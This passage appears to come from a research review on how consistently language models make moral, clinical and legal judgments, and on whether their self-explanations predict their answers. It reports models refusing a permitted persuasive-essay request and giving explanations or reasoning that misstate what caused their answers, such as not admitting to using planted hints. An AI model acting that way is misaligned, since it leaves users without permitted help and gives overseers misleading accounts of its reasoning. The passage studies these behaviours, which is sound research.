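Keeping to one theory lowered the models' scores by 7.4 points when they reasoned in steps and made almost no difference otherwise. But the right-hand column averages the results for five theories, one of which derives morality from bargains between self-interested people. A model that applied that theory faithfully could easily give answers that differ from the everyday moral judgments in the answer key. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that consistency makes a model reason badly. The results fit the idea that everyday morality draws on several theories, and if it does, using more than one isn't necessarily a sign of confused reasoning.

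When free to choose, models seldom kept to one theory. Huang and colleagues had another model divide 100 points among the five theories at each of the four steps. Across about 3,600 chains of reasoning from GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, the same theory received the most points at every step only 16.4% to 17.8% of the time. However, the leading theory at a given step averaged fewer than 30 points, so a small shift in emphasis could change which one led. Counting these changes may therefore make the reasoning look less stable than it is.

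### Judging others for the same inference

A person may use statistics about men and women in her own reasoning but condemn someone else for doing so. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) tested two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for this pattern. They repeated experiments that Banaji and two colleagues had run on people and published in 2019.

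In the main experiment, GPT-4o and Claude were told that one of two people, a man and a woman, was a pilot and the other a flight attendant, and estimated how likely each was to be the pilot. Both models rated the man as more likely. After some unrelated questions, they received a second scenario, in which a man and a woman had both performed surgery and "Person X" considered the man more likely to be a doctor. They then rated Person X's statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. GPT-4o's median rating was 2 on every quality and Claude's was 1, while people's medians were between 3 and 4.

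The surgery case is a poor test for these models, so it doesn't establish the double standard it appears to show. Suppose one of two hospital workers is a doctor and the other a nurse, with a 70% chance that the man is the doctor. If 80% of doctors and 5% of nurses perform surgery, learning that the man has operated raises the probability that he is the doctor to 97%, while learning that the woman has operated raises hers to only 87%. But if nurses never perform surgery, the probability is 100% in both cases, and gender makes no difference. In a separate experiment, the two models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at 0% in at least 99% of conversations. By those estimates, Person X was wrong, and the models had good reason to give the statement a low accuracy rating.

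A supplementary experiment is more revealing because its clues are less conclusive. In each case, a man and a woman had both carved up a pig, poured concrete or put out a fire, which people can do without being a butcher, a construction worker or a firefighter. The table shows how often people and models considered the man more likely to have the matching job, with the surgery case for comparison.

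| | Doctor | Butcher | Construction worker | Firefighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7% | 36% | 42% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 4% | 44% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 1% | 61% |

Neither model's answers fit the principle "use the statistics" or the principle "treat men and women alike". The two models departed from equal treatment on different jobs, so their answers can't both have tracked how male-dominated each job is. Their average ratings of Person X also varied more across the three manual jobs than people's did. Claude's ranged from 1.06 to 2.39 and GPT-4o's from 2.50 to 3.58, compared with 3.48 to 3.82 for people.

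The paper's main text describes people's condemnation as varying by profession, but the supplement reports no significant difference between three of the professions. People did judge the doctor case very differently. Each person saw only one profession, so a steady group average doesn't show that any individual would apply one principle to every profession. Each model's figures come from 210 conversations per profession with that same model, so differences between professions are changes in its own judgment.

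Disapproval didn't always affect what the models did. Vitali and Banaji told them they had money to share with Person X. Claude gave nothing to a Person X who considered the man more likely than the woman to be a doctor, and 15 cents to one who considered them equally likely. GPT-4o gave 14 and 15 cents respectively, although it had rated the first Person X harshly.

### When the rule is exact

Models do much better with a rule that leaves little to interpret. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) gave eight models nine scenarios from healthcare, finance and education, each with explicit criteria. In one, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 and the lender requires 680. One version adds a distressing story about the applicant's housing and safety, and another adds a neutral passage of about the same length. The model should refuse the loan in both. In a third version,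 the applicant's score is 700 and the model should approve the loan.

The emotional stories had almost no influence on the models' decisions. The effect was 0.003 on *Cohen's h*, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions. If half the applicants would otherwise succeed, that is a change of about 0.15 percentage points. For people, the researchers cite values between 0.3 and 0.8, or roughly 15 to 36 points. Those values come from other experiments, some on jurors told to disregard inadmissible evidence, so the comparison is only approximate. The models' result held when the researchers removed the instruction to ignore the stories.

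The models also passed 82.2% of the tests in which a relevant fact changed, so they weren't just repeating one answer. But their failures on the rest are a far bigger problem than the small effect of the emotional stories. Seven of the eight models also reversed their decisions when bluntly told to approve the application regardless.

The lender's rule contains a threshold, whereas a general endorsement of sacrificing one life for five leaves the limit unspecified. Some of the inconsistency in the earlier studies may therefore come from principles that are too general to decide the cases. Similarly, a doctor who promises to put her patient's welfare first hasn't said what she will do if he refuses a scan.

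### Rules that developers write

Developers write rules for their models that range from exact instructions to broad ideals. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) proposed that, at a minimum, a developer's model should follow these rules when the developer's own model judges its answers. They call this *three-way consistency* because the rules, the answers and the judgments of those answers must all agree.

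GPT-4.1 wrote prompts to test each rule, and the researchers kept 20 per rule. A model answered the prompts, and a model from the same developer judged whether each answer followed the rule. Anthropic's models passed 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%.

Each developer had different rules, so these figures don't rank the developers by how well their models obey. Google's rules came from a 2022 paper on Sparrow, a research chatbot, not a document written for Gemini. The researchers also chose prompts to draw out both good and bad answers, so the scores don't estimate how often models break their rules in ordinary use. A model that misunderstood a rule might approve its own violations, but the scores were similar when the researchers averaged the verdicts of judges from all three developers.

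A low score can also come from a badly worded rule. The version of OpenAI's Model Spec in the study required models to try to prevent imminent harm without being "prescriptive about the solution", and to acknowledge their lack of expertise and offer generic advice. In one test, the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, although the situation called for CPR. By the same reading, a model that told the man with the swollen calf to see someone today might have broken the rule. The models followed the rule's purpose but not its wording, so the low score is better evidence about the wording than about whether they act on a principle of preventing harm.

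### Conflicts inside the document

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such problems on a much larger scale. They drew pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had models write user requests that brought the two values into conflict. One request was for a paragraph with no caveats promising a company's board that moving to the cloud would halve its IT costs. Here, following the user's instructions conflicts with giving sound business advice.

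This produced more than 300,000 distinct scenarios. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to them, and Claude 4 Opus scored how strongly each response favoured or opposed each value. The models differed substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios.

The researchers then examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o3 and o4-mini, five OpenAI models that shared one specification. They reasoned that if models trained on the same specification behave very differently, the specification may be unclear. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro read the specification and judged by majority vote whether each response complied. The table covers 1,000 scenarios of each kind.

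| Scenarios | All five responses complied | No response clearly complied |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

When none of the five complies, the reason may be that the rules make compliance impossible. In some scenarios, for example, the user wanted information that could serve either research or harm. Refusing went against the rule to assume good intentions, and answering went against the safety rules.

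In other failures, models put one rule ahead of another. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The refusals fit the document's emphasis on factual accuracy, but the document also required models to present views from any part of the spectrum of opinion. One of its examples was writing a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral objections.

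Outright contradictions are probably a small part of the problem. Even in the high-disagreement scenarios, at least one of the five responses complied in about 95% of cases, so a model could usually have satisfied the document. The scenarios also force difficult choices by design, which makes conflicts more common than in ordinary conversations.

Vagueness in the document seems to matter more. The three judges' verdicts had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems with 48.1% of 5,000 responses and o3 with 35.5%. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 accepted the response because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. The document didn't specify which reading was right, so part of any adherence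 score depends on the choice of judge.

OpenAI has since reorganised the document under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI, October 2026). It also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, on the grounds that more capable models need judgment in cases the instructions don't cover.

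This should reduce the number of cases in which the sensible action breaks a narrowly worded rule, but it makes adherence harder to score. Almost anyone can check whether a refusal is one sentence long, as the earlier version recommended, but competent judges could disagree about whether repeatedly urging the man with the swollen calf to see a doctor shows care or disrespects his agency.

A tester can still compare the model's decisions with one another. If the model respects one patient's refusal of a scan and overrides another's, the two cases should differ in something that matters, such as the risk of waiting.

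## Do a model's explanations predict its next answer?

The physician with the calf case told her patient that long immobility can cause a clot, so he can predict what she would say to a woman whose calf has swollen after two weeks in bed. If she sent the woman home, he would wonder whether immobility had decided his own case. A chatbot's *self-explanation*, its account of why it gave an answer, should likewise let a user predict its answers to related questions. If those predictions hold, the answer and the explanation may well come from one domain model.

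*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a test of free-text explanations, called *counterfactual simulatability*. An observer reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and predicts how the model will answer an altered question. The model then answers the altered question. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, the observer should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but then answered that it wasn't hard to find pork belly there.

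When an explanation implied an answer to an altered version of the question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave that answer about 80% of the time. But the questions had yes-or-no answers, and the study didn't measure how well observers would have predicted the models' answers without the explanations.

### Subtracting the guesswork

Later studies have observers predict twice, without the explanation and then with it:

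gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without it)

Suppose an observer predicts a chatbot's answers to 100 variations on the calf case. She gets 70 right when she knows only its first answer, and 79 when she also sees its explanation. The gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, so the normalised gain is 0.30. A normalised gain of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative one means it made her predictions worse.

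Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, calculated this for 18 models using 7,000 pairs of cases. These were mostly real records of patients, employees and bank customers, along with some moral dilemmas. Except in the dilemmas, the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age. Five models, four of them among the 18, acted as observers, and the table averages their results.

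| Model explaining itself | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Normalised gain | All five observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 0.11 | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 0.36 | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 0.35 | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 0.28 | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 0.35 | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 0.28 | 7.8% |

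Every model's explanations helped predict its next answer, but those from very small models helped least. Beyond a modest size, a model's capability made little difference. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, had the highest score, 0.37.

Some of the gain came from observers predicting fewer changes that didn't happen. When a model's answer had stayed the same, observers wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation and in 12% to 20% with it. The two strongest observers, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, made this mistake least often and gained only about 5 points each. Their normalised gains work out at about 0.23, compared with about a third for the weaker observers.

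The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model that gave the same answer but belonged to another family. The replacements produced 88% to 95% of the original gain, so most of the help came from reasons that any capable model might have given for that answer. The remaining advantage, 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain, may reflect some self-knowledge in the model.

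Model observers can also do well without using an explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of simple text classifiers. The researchers chose examples so that each classifier was wrong on half of them. An observer that always gave the correct answer would therefore match the classifier 50% of the time. Observers that saw only the task and the category names matched it more than 70% of the time on several datasets, so they must have shared many of its mistakes. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions. Subtracting an observer's accuracy without explanations from its accuracy with them corrects for this, but a small difference may then mean that the observer ignored a good explanation.

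### People became more confident than accurate

People may use explanations differently from models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both people and models. They took yes-or-no questions that require some background reasoning and altered them in seven ways, such as changing "all" to "some" or adding a relevant fact. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to the altered questions, first without its explanations and then with them.

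The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Seeing each question a second time may have made them more confident, but a user who feels much surer of what a chatbot will do next after reading an explanation may have learned very little.

The explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the altered question. They helped little when the alteration changed a condition they hadn't mentioned, and some details were misleading. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and replaced a correct prediction with a wrong one.

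Model observers gained far more, about 31 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, but these gains seem to overstate what they learned. Without explanations, the weaker observer's accuracy on one set of questions was only 40.5%, below chance, probably because observers could decline to guess. Some of its improvement may therefore come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, a model observer made the same prediction as the volunteers only about 60% of the time, so it was a poor substitute for them.

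### Three faults that look alike

A wrong prediction doesn't show what is wrong with the explanation. Suppose a chatbot tells the man with the swollen calf to see someone today because he has just taken a long flight.

The explanation may be false. To check, a tester can delete the mention of the flight from the message and ask again several times. If the advice never changes, the flight probably wasn't the reason for it, although its influence could be hidden if the message contains another reason sufficient for the same advice.

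A different explanation might be too vague. "Leg symptoms can be serious, so it's best to be careful" could accurately describe how the chatbot decides, but nobody could use it to predict what advice the marathon runner would get.

An explanation can also be true of one answer but not of the next. Deleting the flight might change the chatbot's advice, which would confirm that the flight mattered. But if the chatbot then sends home the woman who has spent two weeks in bed, its domain model doesn't apply immobility as a general reason.

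A dilemma in the study by Mayne and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell these faults apart. A car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. Since nothing else had changed, the principle looks like a false account of the first decision. But each model answered each question only once, so the reversal could be random. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

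Explanations helped least on these dilemmas, where the average normalised gain was 0.06, compared with 0.43 for predicting diabetes. For all the Gemma 3 models, explanations of moral decisions made the observers' predictions worse.

### Editing the prompt to find the cause

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of check and ran it on prompts drawn mostly from real chatbot conversations. Their system collects 30 responses to each prompt and uses Claude Opus 4.6 to look for unexpected behaviour in them. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new responses to each version, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

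In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma described the range incorrectly in 26 of 30 responses, treating "max" as the upper limit. The parameter names had caused the mistake, which appeared in only one of 30 responses when the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

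The researchers turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if by no more than 15. From the conversation alone, Claude Opus 4.8 correctly identified 73% of the edits that changed Gemma's behaviour and 74% of those that didn't. None of the three tools it was given for reading Gemma's internal activity improved its predictions.

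The researchers also asked Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B why they had behaved as they did, and showed these explanations to five observer models. The observers predicted no better than they had from the conversations alone. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, most cases listed a few features that might matter, whereas here any phrase in a long conversation could be the cause. The researchers deliberately chose surprising behaviours, so the result may not apply to ordinary answers.

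Models may be better at naming a change that would alter their answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often suggested an edit to a text that did change their own answer, with the rate rising 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. This test is easier because many different edits would usually work, and the one a model suggests needn't involve whatever produced the original answer.

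### Can a model learn to predict its own changes?

Karvonen and colleagues also trained the two Qwen models on tens of thousands of these claims, each with a yes-or-no answer, then tested the models on a kind of question that hadn't appeared in training. Each prompt contained a hint, either a user's opinion about who was at fault in a dispute or a suggested answer to an exam question. The model had to say whether removing the hint would change its answer.

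The first figure in each cell of the table is how often the predictor answered yes when the hint had changed the answer. The second is how often it did so when the hint had made little difference. A perfect predictor would score 100% and 0%.

| Model and hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 predicting the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, opinion | 100%, 100% | 82%, 9% | 67%, 12% |
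| Qwen3-8B, exam answer | 99%, 99% | 83%, 53% | 75%, 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, opinion | 0%, 0% | 11%, 0% | 32%, 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam answer | 19%, 1% | 45%, 1% | 62%, 3% |

Before training, the small model answered yes to almost every question and the large one answered no, so neither model's answers revealed much about what had influenced it. Training improved both, but the large model still failed to identify most of the opinions that had influenced it.

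The models may have learned about their own habits from the examples without learning to introspect. To test this, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, and it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Training Qwen on data about Llama gave the same result. Similarly, a doctor's colleague could learn as much about her judgments from a regression on her past decisions as she could.

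Training the models to write full explanations was less successful. The new explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific and confident about causes but often wrong. Developers can also train a model to behave as its explanations describe, but in *Self-CTRL* (2026) this made the model more predictable even to observers who hadn't seen the explanations.

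### How a plausible explanation can be false

A language model learns to explain itself from explanations people have written, so it can give the usual explanation for a task even if it did the task another way. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes an example from research that traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model added 36 and 59 partly with something like a look-up table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

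Chen and colleagues also had a model justify the answer it had rejected. Its replies to altered questions matched those explanations only 38% of the time, compared with 83% for explanations of answers it had chosen. Across the study, how convincing people found an explanation did not correlate with how well it predicted the model's answers. Training models to produce explanations that people like may therefore not make them more accurate.

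The best-known evidence of false explanations comes from tests with planted hints. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using a hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also cite a warning that such tests can exaggerate the problem. Both models date from early 2025, and newer models follow planted hints less often, so the tests provide less evidence about them.

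### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Reasoning that a model writes before answering, known as a *chain of thought*, is more likely than a later explanation to describe what caused the answer, because it is part of the model's input when the model answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), also by Hong and Roth, compared the two using three small open models that answered questions about a passage. Chains of thought raised an observer's accuracy in predicting the models' answers by 18 to 24 points, while explanations written afterwards raised it by 3 to 4. But Llama 3 8B's reasoning also improved predictions of the other models' answers by about 18 points, compared with 24 for its own, so much of the benefit probably came from what the reasoning revealed about the passage.

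*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, July 2026) describes a dispute about whether the meaning of a model's written reasoning matters. In a 2024 study, models could use strings of dots in place of readable reasoning. In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, and performance on a formal task didn't suffer. Another 2025 study found that 30% to 60% of the steps written by leading open models had minimal influence on their answers to mathematics questions.

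Kambhampati hypothesizes that the text a model writes before its answer works like mumbling to jog one's memory. It makes a good answer more likely to come next, whether or not it describes how the model finds one. The experiments show that meaningful text isn't always necessary, but it may still matter in some cases. Steps that can be removed may be redundant, as when someone checks a sum twice.

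Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that its models reason as a person would, and that the failures in an earlier Apple study don't affect models from GPT-5.5 onwards. His comments address doubts about whether the models can reason reliably. But neither his comments nor a correct answer can establish that the models' written reasoning accurately describes how they reach an answer.

Task difficulty probably matters. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer, and that models often keep writing after they have settled on one. A model that can recognise the calf case immediately may be writing a justification for an answer it already has, while one that has to calculate a dose over several steps is more likely to be using what it writes to reach the answer.

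A model's written reasoning may leave out something important even when the model uses it. Karvonen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked it to write a story about two of them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When they moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only four of 30 responses. The show was just as famous at the bottom, so its position had mattered much more than the stated reason.

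Users of the leading commercial models usually can't see the raw reasoning, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish it. The man with the swollen calf would see at most a summary. He could still ask what the chatbot would have advised if he hadn't flown, then check by describing his case without the flight in a new conversation.

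## How do models and practitioners compare on the same cases?

Suppose a researcher sends the message about the swollen calf to 25 physicians. Eighteen tell the man to see someone today and seven tell him to wait. She then sends the same message to a chatbot in 25 separate conversations, and it answers "today" every time. The physicians' answers show between-person variation, while the chatbot's show within-model variation, so the comparison can't establish whether the chatbot is more consistent than an individual physician.

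The vote is consistent with the doctors reversing their answers anywhere from 0% to 40% of the time. The rate would be zero if 18 of them always say "today" and the other seven never do. It would be 40% if each doctor has a 72% chance of saying "today" on every reading (2 × 0.72 × 0.28, by the formula for repeat readings). Most studies that give models and practitioners the same cases cannot narrow this range, because they repeat the question only to the models. A like-for-like comparison would set one doctor's repeated answers against one model's, or the spread among doctors against the spread among different models.

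### Fifty dilemmas for doctors and models

Chandak and colleagues built a benchmark of clinical dilemmas called VALUEPRISM. A language model drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed, some because the decision depended mainly on medical evidence rather than values. In one of the remaining 50, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain. The parents want all life-sustaining treatment, while several clinicians worry that the procedures are disproportionate. The adviser must choose between continuing ventilation and moving to comfort care.

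Twenty-five US physicians judged each of the 50 cases once, and on 24 cases neither option won more than 70% of the votes. Twelve models judged each case ten times. Eleven of them had a median entropy of zero, meaning they gave the same recommendation all ten times on at least half the cases. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten on 82% of the cases. These results compare variation within each model with variation between physicians, so they don't show how consistent each physician is. On the physicians' median case, which split 18 to 7, the rate at which physicians would reverse their own judgments if asked again could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

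The models' consistency didn't depend on the original prompt's requirement to pick one option. When the researchers removed that requirement and retested ten of the models, about 99% of responses still recommended one option, and median entropy stayed at zero.

The rewording test described at the start used the same cases with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers separated each case into neutral facts and phrases that carried a value, such as a patient's wish to avoid surgery. They reworded those phrases at five levels, from 20% to 100% of the words, and the amount of rewording explained less than 0.3% of the variation in flip rates. Reversing the meaning changed far more decisions, so the three models were responding to what the phrases meant. The physicians saw only the original cases, so the test can't show whether doctors ignore wording as well as the models did,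 or respond more strongly than the models to a change in a patient's wishes.

The models did not waver most on the cases that divided the physician panel. A typical panel member might have, just as the radiologists wavered most on the cases that divided them. The correlation between a model's entropy on a case and the physicians' entropy averaged −0.005, and for individual models it ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. This test is weak because a model that hardly wavers has little variation to correlate. The radiologists were also looking for signs of disease, where conflicting cues can make a single reader waver, whereas a physician who puts a patient's wishes first may not waver on a value dilemma even if many colleagues disagree.

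### Do the same priorities explain the choices?

If settled priorities lie behind a set of decisions, one set of weights should predict them across cases. Chandak and colleagues tested this with a form of policy capturing. They used four values from medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Each option in a case scores +1 if it promotes a value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. The difference between the two options' scores, Δ, enters this equation:

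log-odds of choosing option 1 = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

Suppose detaining a psychiatric patient promotes beneficence and violates autonomy, while discharging her promotes autonomy and leaves beneficence unaffected. Compared with discharging her, detaining her scores +1 on beneficence and −2 on autonomy. Someone who gives beneficence a weight of 1 and autonomy a weight of 0.5 is equally likely to choose either option, because 1 − 1 = 0. Doubling the weight on beneficence raises the log-odds of detaining her to 1 and the probability to 73%.

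The researchers converted the weights into shares that total 100%. The pooled physicians gave autonomy 43.7%, while GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro gave it between 6.1% and 12.8%. The other eight models were no further from the pooled physicians than 95% of the individual physicians were.

These profiles can also be used to test whether 12 models differ from each other as much as 25 physicians do. The average distance between two profiles, where 0 means identical, was 0.100 for the models and 0.114 for the physicians, with no clear difference between the groups. So models that hardly vary from one conversation to the next may still differ from each other about as much as physicians do. The physicians' figure is probably a little too high, because each physician's profile came from only 50 answers and estimation errors push profiles apart.

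The profiles depend heavily on how people score the options. When physicians rescored the options, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value, and only two kept all four values in the same order. The ranking of models by their distance from the physicians changed much less.

Recommendations also change between versions of a model. In July 2026 the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave near-unanimous answers on 92% of the cases, up from 80% for GPT-5.2, but its majority recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's on six of the 50. Someone who asked either version about the same dilemma several times would usually get consistent answers, but couldn't tell from them that the other version might recommend the opposite.

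### Preventive care in five minutes

*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) compares seven models with 137 physicians surveyed in 2017. The physicians rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to discuss each of about a dozen preventive services with two patients, both smokers with obesity and high blood pressure. They gave ratings for a 40-minute visit and for a shorter one with only five minutes for prevention. The models, which included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, each took the same survey 137 times, answering each time as a different invented physician with a stated age, sex and level of experience.

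The researchers measured the standard deviation of the ratings for each service. The table gives the median across services.

| | Models | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1, long visit | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Patient 1, short visit | 0.55 | 1.39 |
| Patient 2, long visit | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| Patient 2, short visit | 0.53 | 1.33 |

The paper calls this consistency, but it compares the spread of ratings among 137 people with the spread among 137 roles played by one model. No person rated the same patient twice, and no model did so in the same role. The models' low spread is more like a good result on a test of whether rewording a prompt changes the answer, since the age of the doctor being played shouldn't change what a patient needs to hear.

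The 137 roles were also a poor substitute for 137 doctors. The models matched the physicians' pattern in 94% of comparisons where the physicians largely agreed about a service, but in 21% where they were divided. On short visits, 38% of physicians were likely to raise lifestyle matters that divided the profession, such as diet and exercise, compared with 8.8% of the simulated physicians. A hospital that consulted a model many times instead of a panel of physicians would seldom get a view that more than a third of the panel held.

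### Ratings of disability and decisions about care

In Poland, a disability board decides whether a person needs constant or long-term care, and its decision can determine whether a parent can afford to give up work. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compares how 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, make this decision. Participants read invented descriptions of people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia, rated each person's functioning from 1 to 5, and then decided whether the person needed such care. Each expert judged ten cases once. The models judged two versions of each case, 20 in total, three times.

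Someone who functions badly should be more likely to need care. But the researchers found no significant relationship between the ratings of functioning and the number of people granted care for either the experts or the models. They conclude that both are inconsistent, though "incoherent" is the more precise term.

The analysis doesn't establish this, because it seems to compare assessors' totals instead of matching each rating with the decision on the same case. Suppose two assessors each rate ten people and grant care to the five they rate lowest. One rates more harshly, so their average rating is 2 and the other's is 4. Each assessor's decisions follow their own ratings exactly, but because both grant care five times, their totals show no relationship between ratings and decisions. The samples were also small, and three runs of one model are not three independent assessors.

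Psychologists granted care in 5.35 cases on average and physicians in 3.67, although the two professions rated functioning similarly. The legal test is whether a person can meet their "basic life needs". In interviews, most psychologists took this to include emotional, social and communication needs, while most physicians thought mainly of eating, dressing and moving around. So the experts' stated criteria fit their decisions, at least at the level of the profession. The models granted care about as often as the physicians and mostly defined the phrase as physicians did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the ability to understand and communicate with others, but it didn't grant care more often as a result.

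The study also included two changes that shouldn't matter. The researchers moved the negative information to the start of some descriptions, and in others they replaced a photograph of a calm or cheerful person with one of the same person looking unhappy. Neither change had a clear effect on the experts or the models. Only the models judged both versions of the same case, so the result for the experts comes from comparing groups.

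### Judges, precedent and sympathy

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent, which should affect the ruling, and in how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which shouldn't. Precedent had a strong effect on GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy had none that the researchers could detect. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the earlier experiment had decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to decide more like a judge, but none worked.

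This experiment compares the average effect of changing a case, not how much anyone's answers vary. It shows that sympathy influenced the judges as a group, but not how many judges it influenced or whether any of them would rule differently on the same file a month later.

*Silicon Formalism*, a follow-up by the same researchers, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. In the case, as Lawtee describes it in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, a passenger is injured in a car accident while a friend is driving. The judges and GPT-5 had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied. Different versions of the case varied where the accident happened, how much sympathy the parties deserved, and whether the governing law was a rule or a standard. A rule might select the place where the accident happened, while a standard might select the place with the closest connection to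 the dispute.

GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer 100% of the time, and the judges did so 52% of the time. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant, and some made mistakes even under the rule.

GPT-5's perfect score is stronger evidence than consistency alone would be. If moving the accident changes which law applies, a model that always chose the same jurisdiction would get some versions wrong. To get every version right, GPT-5 had to respond to the location and ignore sympathy, which are the two parts of the test for a stable domain model. However, it did this on only one type of case, which had an answer the researchers could score.

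The judges' 52% shows little about how consistent each judge is, because it pools the decisions of 61 people. Like the doctors' vote, it could arise if the judges disagreed with one another but would each repeat their own decision, or if every judge decided almost at random.

### Inconsistent judges or a richer idea of justice?

One interpretation is that the judges in the choice-of-law experiment were less reliable than the AI. They reached inconsistent outcomes and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of an April 2026 lecture by Eric Posner.

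Posner and Saran favour another reading. In *Judge AI*, as quoted by the US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, they write that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result. They add that GPT-4o decided in nearly the same way as the students, so it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals.

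That argument assumes that experience had made the judges better at what the experiment measured. Experience might also have given them habits that neither the law nor justice supports. Posner's lecture offers a different explanation for the model's formalism: models learn from the "official story" of law in published opinions, not from whatever else influenced the judges who wrote them. Students also learn largely from published opinions, which could explain why they resembled GPT-4o, whether experience had improved the judges or given them bad habits.

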